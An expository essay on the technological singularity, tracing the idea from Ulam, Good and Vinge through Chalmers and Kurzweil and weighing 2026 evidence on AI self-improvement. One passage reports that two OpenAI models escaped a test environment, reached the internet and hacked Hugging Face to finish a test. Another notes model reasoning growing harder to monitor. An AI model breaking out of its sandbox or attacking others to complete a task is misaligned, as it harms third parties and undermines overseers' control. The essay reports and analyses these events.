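# Whether humanity will take part in the technological singularity or be shut out of it

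## Two meanings of the singularity

The technological singularity is the expected point at which an intelligence greater than ours begins to drive progress, making change too fast for people to follow. That intelligence might be a machine, a person with an altered brain, or a group of people and computers working so closely that the group outthinks any of its members. There is no agreed way to measure whether this point has arrived. Writers disagree about whether it will come, when, and whether it is a moment or a stretch of decades.

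They also disagree about where it leaves people. The participation reading is that humans go through the singularity and become part of what comes after, using AI tools, brain implants, biological enhancement or uploading (moving a mind from a brain to a computer). The threshold reading is that the singularity ends human affairs as we know them, regardless of who or what survives it. Both readings are old, and some of the founding texts contain both.

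### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into this debate through an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating pace of technology and the changes it brought to the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam did not record which of them chose the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit.

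The sentence comes right after an account of von Neumann worrying aloud that civilization might come to care less about abstract science, and that quite different things might occupy people's minds in the future. No machine smarter than a person appears in the passage, and people go on existing in it, with other interests and in other circumstances.

The idea of the smarter machine came from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Good's account is hopeful, even though people do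 not become the machine in it. "The survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, Good wrote, in a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took up the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and gave the idea its lasting form ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opened with the threshold reading at its bluntest. Within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and "shortly after, the human era will be ended". Vinge would be surprised, he added, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He then named four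 routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity
- links between people and computers so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect

Three of these four routes build on human intelligence. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, a term that now usually includes biology too. He thought it was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. In *Technological Singularity*, the version he published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) observed in a parenthesis that amplification "allows our participation in a kind of transcendence". He admitted in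 the same passage that he was disappointed. He had hoped amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but he was unsure that it would, partly because it might create an elite.

Vinge also narrowed the term. He thought von Neumann had used it for ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered the arrival of superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb.

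The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made human participation part of the definition. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, available online from the Kurzweil Library, describes a future period, with no single date, in which human thinking merges with technology and the result is "still human" but leaves its biological roots behind. Kurzweil expected this before the middle of the century, based on his theory that technological change accelerates exponentially. He was more explicit in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. As the Times of Israel blogger Daniel S. Smith quotes him, he predicted that our minds would escape the skull and grow "millions-fold", and called this "the core of my definition of the Singularity". If machines alone became superintelligent and people stayed exactly as they are, Good's explosion would have fully occurred, but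 the singularity by Kurzweil's later definition would not.

### One word for several claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, tried to clear up the resulting confusion in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. One is named after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from within which nothing, not even light, can escape.

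| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Change follows smooth curves, so one can forecast fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind | Only a mind at least as smart could foresee what a superhuman mind will do, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
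| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than the smartest humans can make smarter minds still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it hits physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099. That forecaster contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, since he is trying to predict what a mind smarter than his own will do. He also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because once minds run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, progress should no longer follow the old curve. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, because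 someone who believes nothing after the event is predictable cannot consistently predict a surge to the limits of physics.

None of the three core claims settles who will take part in the singularity. In Yudkowsky's illustration of the feedback loop, humans with brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, would probably use their added intelligence to design better interfaces. The strong event-horizon claim gives the threshold reading less support than people often assume. If nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity, then nobody can foresee that humans will be missing from it, so that prediction needs a separate argument.

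Eden (2016) later tried to clarify the term in *The Singularity Controversy*, written for the Sapience Project, a London think tank. The paper grew out of conference sessions in 2009 and 2010 and a 2013 book in which critics answered each essay. Eden concluded that all careful accounts share three ingredients: acceleration, a break in history, and superintelligence. But Eden also found that the word stands for two quite different scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and another in which humans do, by merging their biology with technology. Eden described the machine scenario as often dystopian and the human one as usually utopian, and blamed the shared name for endless confusion in the press.

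The division is useful, but it doesn't determine which scenario is hopeful and which is frightening. Vinge found some of his own proposals for amplifying people "a little scary", and Good looked to a machine for human survival. The scenarios can also happen in sequence, with machines first and enhanced humans later. Some people who accept the other parts of the idea doubt that there will be a break in history. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson expects both acceleration and superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank the step to superintelligence above earlier leaps in complexity, such as the origin of life. If Chaisson is right, superintelligence could arrive without the special kind of threshold that the threshold reading assumes.

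Leaders of technology companies now use the word more loosely and apply it to the present. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "we are past the event horizon". By July 2026 he was saying that the world was "in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and in December he said it was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Newsweek's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). The payments company Stripe told its investors that the singularity began on January 1, 2026, but also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked", according to TechSpot (2026).

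Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more careful definition in an October speech to the International Monetary Fund, which he published as a newsletter, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until humans struggle to keep up, and argued that, by that measure, the evidence of 2026 showed it had begun. His definition concerns pace and leaves open whether people take part in the process or only watch it. Clark spent most of the speech on how humanity might share in the benefits.

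### Four places for people afterwards

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers directly addressed the question about people. He first distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means any accelerating technological change with unpredictable results. In the strict sense, it means a point where speed and intelligence become infinite, which known physics appears to rule out. Chalmers used the word in an intermediate sense, to mean Good's intelligence explosion. He defined superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

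Chalmers saw four options for humans in a world that contains such minds: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. Isolation means that people survive but have little or no contact with the superior minds, perhaps because one group has moved into a virtual world. Inferiority means that the two share a world and interact, with people as the lesser party. Integration means that humans become superintelligent themselves.

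Only integration fits the participation reading fully. Extinction and isolation both fit the threshold reading, though in isolation people survive and might live much as they do now while the major developments happen elsewhere. Inferiority is harder to place because people in that position might enjoy cures and comforts that no human could have invented, yet have no part in deciding what happens next. Under the two readings, this counts as being left behind, although someone cured by the new medicine might disagree.

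Chalmers clearly preferred meeting the machines as peers to isolation or inferiority. He compared isolation to a cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. He thought inferiority might not be workable, since artificial systems would run enormously faster than we do. Even if it worked, it would threaten to make human lives less significant. He allowed that inferiority might be more bearable if the machines valued our happiness above everything else, but this did not change his preference.

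Integration could come about by enhancing brains, or by emulating them on a computer and enhancing the emulation. This might produce the first greater-than-human intelligence, or it might happen later, because greater-than-human machines already exist by then and have been designed to value our enhancement. Either way, Chalmers wrote, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run. Whether the resulting beings would still be "humanity" depends on what that word means.

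### Who counts as humanity

The word "humanity" can mean at least three things. In everyday use, it means everyone now alive, and the philosophical paper *‘Humanity’* notes that the Cambridge English Dictionary defines the word in much this way. It can also mean the biological species, *Homo sapiens*, which outlasts any of its members. Or it can mean our species together with whatever descends from it by birth, redesign or copying.

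Suppose that everyone alive today dies at an ordinary age. A century from now, some of their descendants replace their brains, piece by piece, with faster hardware, and become superintelligent while still remembering where they came from. Nobody harms the rest, but they have fewer and fewer children, and after another two centuries the last unaltered person dies. Whether humanity took part in the singularity depends on what "humanity" means. The people alive today did not take part, because they died before it started. The species did not either, and it has died out. Humanity in the widest sense, which includes the altered descendants, took part fully. If the same technology arrived in 2040 and everyone accepted it, the people alive today would take part, but the species still would not.

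A thought experiment in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the think tank IEET, shows that the difficulty does not depend on computers. In it, natural selection acts on humans for millions of years until we become a new species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so anyone who treats the end of the species as the catastrophe to avoid would have to count this happy outcome as a catastrophe.

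Kurzweil's claim that the merged world will be "still human" stretches even the widest meaning. In his account, the human quality that remains is the drive to reach past our present limits. A superintelligent descendant would easily meet that test, perhaps better than we do. But the test makes the participation reading very hard to refute, because almost any successor that grew out of human technology and kept expanding could meet it, and it is little help to a person who wants to know whether she herself will be there.

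Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions on whether human extinction would be bad. On equivalence views, it is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, for example because people die early or in pain. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because of what else is lost, such as all later lives and achievements. Pro-extinctionists hold that our species ought to disappear, in some versions so that a better successor can take over. A pro-extinctionist could therefore consider the singularity a success if it happened as the threshold reading describes.

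### Ways of being left out

A person can end up outside the singularity for quite different reasons:

- It never happens. Vinge took this possibility seriously. If single neurons compute far more than most experts of his day assumed, the hardware of 1992 fell short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion, and computers might stop improving before anything "woke up".
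- The person dies first. This depends on dates, and the record of forecasts is poor. Chalmers lists Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and one by Yudkowsky of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later abandoned.
- Only machines cross. People may then be extinct, isolated or inferior.
- Only some people cross. Others may lack the money or the health for it, live in the wrong country, or simply not want to.
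- The person who crosses does not survive the change. A computer may hold a mind with all of someone's memories and none of their consciousness, or a conscious mind that is somebody else.
- Someone forbids the crossing or withholds the means. A government might outlaw a brain implant, or a company might keep its strongest system for its own use.

Only forbidding and withholding count as denial in the strict sense, because denial requires someone who could have let a person in and refused. A woman who dies of cancer ten years too early has lost her chance, but nobody took it from her, and a man who turns down an implant has made a choice. Poverty is a less clear case, since it may result from somebody's refusal to share. The distinction affects what people can do about being shut out. They can argue with whoever refused, vote them out or take them to court, but overcoming a biological limit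 takes research.

Preventing the singularity is different from excluding particular people from it, because if it is prevented, nobody takes part. Chalmers included "active prevention" among the things that could keep an intelligence explosion from occurring, along with disasters and a lack of inclination. Restrictions on machines can even be meant to keep people involved. According to Sanders, Altman argued in December 2026 that governments will need to limit how far AI outruns human intelligence, so that people can still understand it and predict what it will do.

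The participation reading and the threshold reading can both be true of one event. In the chapter that defines the singularity as a merger, Kurzweil wrote that technology would grow so steeply that it would "appear to rupture the fabric of human history" from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". People whose minds had sped up along with the machines would notice no rupture. Vinge drew the same division in the best outcome he could imagine, where humans "become their own successors" and those who stay unaltered are treated kindly, perhaps with the appearance of being the masters. Altman does not think his limit on AI has to last forever, because he expects that people "will get smarter". In that case, people as they are now would be shut out for a time, but they or their children could take part later.

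## Why human affairs might not continue

Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann gives no reason why human affairs could not continue past the singularity. The threshold reading needs one, and there are three candidates. Events might move too fast for people to decide anything in time. People might have the time but be unable to follow the reasons for what happens. Or they might have both time and understanding, but what they want might no longer determine the outcome. These are all ways of losing control, but each can happen without the others.

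### Speed, comprehension and power

Suppose a city lets software run its traffic lights, power grid and hospital admissions, and the software makes ten million small decisions a day. A clerk could check any one of them in a minute, but checking a day's decisions would take her nineteen years without sleep. The council can still change the software's instructions or switch it off, and the city will then run as the council asked. In this case, people have lost only the chance to review decisions before they take effect.

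People can fail to understand something however slowly it happens. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that in November 2026 mathematicians at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days just to read it. The computer check lets people be certain that the theorem is true, but it doesn't give them a reason they can hold in their heads. Someone may yet find a short explanation. The proof has no power over anybody, and people can study it for as long as they want.

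People could lose power to machines that are no faster or smarter than they are. If a port replaced its dockworkers with machines that were just as quick and clever but cheaper, the dockworkers would understand what the machines were doing and have plenty of time to object. But they could no longer close the port by striking. If this happened in one trade after another, people could gradually lose their influence.

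Only the loss of power ends human affairs outright. A council that cannot keep up with its software or follow the software's reasoning can still give it orders, as rulers have always done with engineers and physicians they did not understand. But the council cannot easily tell when its orders should change, so losing speed or comprehension can lead to losing power.

### Faster minds and different minds

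In his 1993 essay, Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could exceed ours. In weak superhumanity, a human-like mind runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would experience a wait of about 114 years if a person took an hour to answer its question. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, capable of thoughts that no human could have at any speed. Vinge doubted, for example, that a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

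Vinge applied the distinction to uploading in September 1998, in a discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) and the economist Robin Hanson also took part. Vinge wrote that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity. The people who uploaded "would not become much greater within themselves", and even if they were immortal they would stay within the limits of their original blueprint, although people outside would be dealing with something superhuman.

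Weak superhumanity therefore threatens people mainly through speed. A fast human-like mind has human reasons and could explain them to anyone who had time to listen. Strong superhumanity is a threat because people may be unable to understand the mind's reasoning, even if it takes a year over each answer. Neither kind automatically takes power from people, but a rival that can do 2,700 years of planning in a day has an obvious advantage.

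### The argument for an explosion

The usual reason for expecting such minds is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers set it out as an argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument then runs:

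1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will come too, also on a scale of centuries.

Each step holds only if there is no "defeater". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave intelligently. Some philosophers object that a brain does something no computer can do. Chalmers answers that premise 1 does not require a computer. If brains rely on some exotic quantum process, engineers could build a device that relies on it too. Others object that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers measures intelligence here entirely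 by behavior, because a system that only acts superintelligent would change the world as much as one with a mind.

In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Now that an AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, premise 1 looks much easier to accept, and most of the doubt is about premise 3. Good argues for premise 3 on the grounds that each machine can design a better one. But endless improvements can still add up to a modest total. If the first machine gains 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

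Chalmers's conclusion also concerns only the existence of superintelligence. An intelligence explosion that took several decades would satisfy his premises and might leave people plenty of time to respond.

### How fast the loop could run

A simple formula shows what the speed depends on. Let I be the ability of AI systems and t the time in years. Then

dI/dt = k·I^a

Here dI/dt is the rate at which ability grows, k sets the pace, and a measures how much existing ability helps produce more. If a were 0, better AI would not help improve AI, and ability would rise in a straight line. Suppose ability starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

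| Years from the start | Ability if a = 0.5 | Ability if a = 1 | Ability if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With a = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. With a = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With a = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. That total time is very sensitive to a. With a = 1.1, it is a century.

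Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky in which only speed improves. Computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the series ends after four years. In the formula this corresponds to a = 2, because speed grows in proportion to itself for each year the researchers experience, and they experience more years the faster they run.

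Ability cannot grow to infinity in a real system. Energy is finite and signals cannot travel faster than light, so growth must level off at some point. How reassuring this is depends on how high the ceiling is. If growth with a = 1.5 slows smoothly toward a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting ability, ability still reaches 500 in the twentieth year and is nearly flat less than two years later. This is not a mathematical singularity, but people whose ability stayed at 1 would hardly notice the difference. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

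Experiments also limit progress because some take a fixed amount of time. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run and is at most twice as able as the last, ability can at most double every three months, however clever the researchers are. That would allow sixteen-fold growth in a year, but this growth is exponential, so it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

A shortage of computing power can weaken the loop further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, a post for the research organization Forethought, breaks the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Computing power matters in the second stage, because a million AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. This could push *a* below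 1 in the formula.

Some improvements to AI algorithms also help much only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers who cannot get more chips would miss most of that benefit. Davidson thinks the effect on the loop is real but probably small. Its size depends on how AI companies measure their progress, and they have not published the data needed to determine it.

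### Whether anyone can see past it

In the 1998 exchange, Finney argued that if superhuman minds do appear, people might still predict some simple things about them, perhaps by reasoning from the general principles of evolution. A common claim is that nobody can say anything about what would follow, because we would understand such minds no better than insects understand us. Finney took the comparison seriously but thought it supported a weaker conclusion. Insects may understand nothing, he argued, but their instincts contain a working model of the world, including people. A butterfly flees from large animals, and because some people do try to catch butterflies, its model of humans is correct as far as it goes. Lice, fleas and roaches have thrived alongside us without predicting anything else that we do.

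This is a reason to doubt that a superhuman mind would be totally unknowable, but the butterfly's rule doesn't help when someone builds a parking lot on its meadow. Insects also evolved their rules over millions of years, as those with worse rules died. People facing a superhuman mind for the first time would have no such evolutionary history to draw on.

Hanson disputed Vinge's claim about speed, which he took to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking. He argued that human progress accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while brains ran at the same speed throughout. Over the following century, computers became vastly faster, but economic growth hardly changed. Finney answered that there might have been too little computing power to matter so far, and that computers would supply most of the world's thinking capacity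 within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then progress might double only every two years or so, and he was not sure that would be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Doubling every two years multiplies ability about a thousandfold in twenty years, but it is still exponential growth (the a = 1 case), with no date at which everything changes.

Finney also suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Some people would rush ahead while others hung back, a strain he called "social shear". Hanson thought this described the existing economy, which has always had more ideas than it could put to use. If Hanson is right, slow adoption would protect people from the worst effects of rapid invention, at least while adoption depends on them.

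In his reply, Vinge claimed less than the others had been debating. He wrote that superhuman intelligence was plausible and would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this did not specify what the world would look like afterwards, and that he enjoyed speculating about it even though he probably had no business doing so. Hanson gave up, saying that as far as he could now tell, Vinge meant only that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

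If superhuman minds are only "less understandable" to us, rather than impossible to understand, we can still make some forecasts about them. But we may not be able to predict whether they would leave us alone, which is the forecast people care about most. That could depend on details of what those minds want, and we may be no more able to work out those details than a butterfly is to work out what we want.

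### Why there might be no break

Chaisson, the physicist who expects superintelligence but no special break, ranks complex things by the energy that flows through each gram per second. The figure rises from stars to plants, animals, brains and human societies. On this scale, superintelligent machines would be one more step in a long series.

Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, argued that much of what people expected from the singularity had already happened. He wrote that companies build Boeing 747s even though no single person fully understands one, and that chief executives base decisions on more processing than any one mind could manage. He compared the market economy to an ocean of minds that forms large structures for a task, such as a moon landing, and then dissolves them. He thought linking brains directly would transform the lives of individuals but change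 little above that level.

These are good arguments against treating superintelligence as a rupture in the history of the universe, but they are less useful for predicting what happens to people. The arrival of humans was also one more step in complexity, and the other great apes now survive only where we let them. Sullivan's comparison is also incomplete, because a corporation is made up of people and has to pay them, persuade them and put up with their strikes. A superintelligence made of machines could do without all of that. People have coped with incomprehensible organizations partly because those organizations needed them, and they could lose that source of power.

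In 1993, the main reason Vinge considered for the singularity never coming was that hardware might stop improving. He suggested that people might fail to automate the design work, and that the result might look like a golden age but also be an end of progress. By September 1998 he was more worried about software. He ranked the possibilities, though he called such bets foolish. He thought the most likely was a very sudden singularity arising from widely distributed systems. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never get beyond software engineering as they knew it and fail to manage the complexity of what they built. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a scenario in which humans and machines gradually become one global organism.

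The software version of this worry is less convincing now. According to Huxiu, OpenAI reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its AI agents could finish on their own rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Programs that write programs could plausibly overcome the obstacle Vinge had in mind, although the agents still couldn't finish more than half of these tasks on their own.

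### What the measurements of 2026 show

Measurement can partly settle whether the loop has started to run. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly it then predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of AI's abilities come from pretraining, and that tracking it is therefore key to understanding the field's progress. His post included the company's own figures.

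*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, plots the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates and fits two straight lines to the results. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Huxiu, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, models began to produce a run of new results on open mathematical problems at around 0.76, and another jump in ability may come between 0.68 and 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, would have taken more than three years at the old rate but takes between five and six months at the new one.

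The break may have an ordinary explanation. In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and then applied a backlog of human research to unused computing power, which would produce a steep fall in loss without any help from AI.

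Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise noted that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, regards loss as an excellent research tool that leaves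 out reinforcement learning entirely.

The two kinds of measurement show progress speeding up at different times. Broad capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested as an explanation that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four capability measures accelerated around when models began reasoning at length before answering. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, did not.

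None of this directly shows AI speeding up AI research, which the loop requires. METR looked for that inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Davidson's summary, progress there had roughly doubled in speed, and METR guessed that AI was the main cause. Growth in the computing power used for training had not sped up. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra research labor is nearly worthless without extra chips. He still finds it plausible that a chip shortage will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

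In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation for the METR findings. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If AI assistance were now adding a second doubling, the leading models should be improving at four times the original rate, but each company has sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training methods later.

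A more direct test of AI as a researcher is *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research judgment.

The benchmark measures how efficiently a model chooses experiments and learns from them. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and computing limit, with at least two experts on each task. The best human attempt is the standard, and a model that matches it in half the computing time scores 2.

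GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human runs. The best score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration therefore came much more from models reaching good answers faster than from the answers getting better.

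Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, and found no component new to the literature in 540 final submissions by models or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' final submissions contained none either, so the result may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The tasks are small and quick to score, and they come with the problem already chosen. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the scores of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

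Choosing what to work on may be harder for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Human agreement was an estimated 77 percent. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

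Neither the loss data nor *TasteVal* establishes that a is greater than 1 in the growth formula. If it were, each doubling would take less time than the one before. Both data sets show a steady trend followed by a steeper one, which could equally result from a single jump in k. It will take more doublings to tell the two explanations apart. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they describe this as a naive extrapolation.

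*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the forecasts implied that AI could handle tasks 33 times as long as it could at OpenAI and 41 times as long as it could at Google.

### Altman's claim that it has arrived

In July 2026, before most of these measurements were made, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that the world was "in the singularity". He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. Altman expected the effects to be "hugely positive", though by December he was calling for limits on how far AI surpasses people.

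A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find material that would help them complete the test. Elon Musk, replying to a post that mentioned the incident, also declared that the singularity had arrived. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He accepted that losing control of an AI would be part of a singularity, but he thought the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task people had given them.

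Altman and Jackson describe different mechanisms. Self-improvement is a matter of speed, and some evidence supports Altman on this. AI is improving faster than it was and may be contributing to its own improvement, although Davidson, gw and nostalgebraist all give reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun. Even if it has, whether people can keep up with decisions depends not only on how fast AI progresses but also on how many decisions they hand over.

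There is weaker evidence that people are also losing their understanding of AI. The 17-million-line proof is one example. Another is Huxiu's report that some of the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has become harder to monitor, which leaves people with less insight into why the model does what it does.

Jackson's objection is about power. The hack shows that AI models can do serious things nobody asked for, and do them before anyone steps in. But the models stopped when OpenAI's staff decided to shut them down.

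## The argument that humans will merge with their machines

One possible way for people to avoid losing power to machines that outthink them is to merge with them. Altman made this argument in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For*. He concluded that a merger, with humans and machines on "one team", was probably the best outcome available. Kurzweil reached the same conclusion from the history of technology. He sees the merger as the next step in a trend that began long before computers, and he has given dates for it.

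### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the trend the law of accelerating returns. Each technology helps people build the next one, so progress keeps getting faster. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the 21st century about a thousand times as much progress as the 20th. He thought the power of information technology doubled about every year, which would increase it a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty.

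Ray Kurzweil does not claim to know which inventions will succeed. He points out that physicists can predict how a gas behaves even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule in it. He also accepts that no technology improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it reaches its limits. But he argues that when one technology levels off, engineers look harder for a replacement, so the successive S-curves together form one long exponential. In computing, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits then replaced single transistors.

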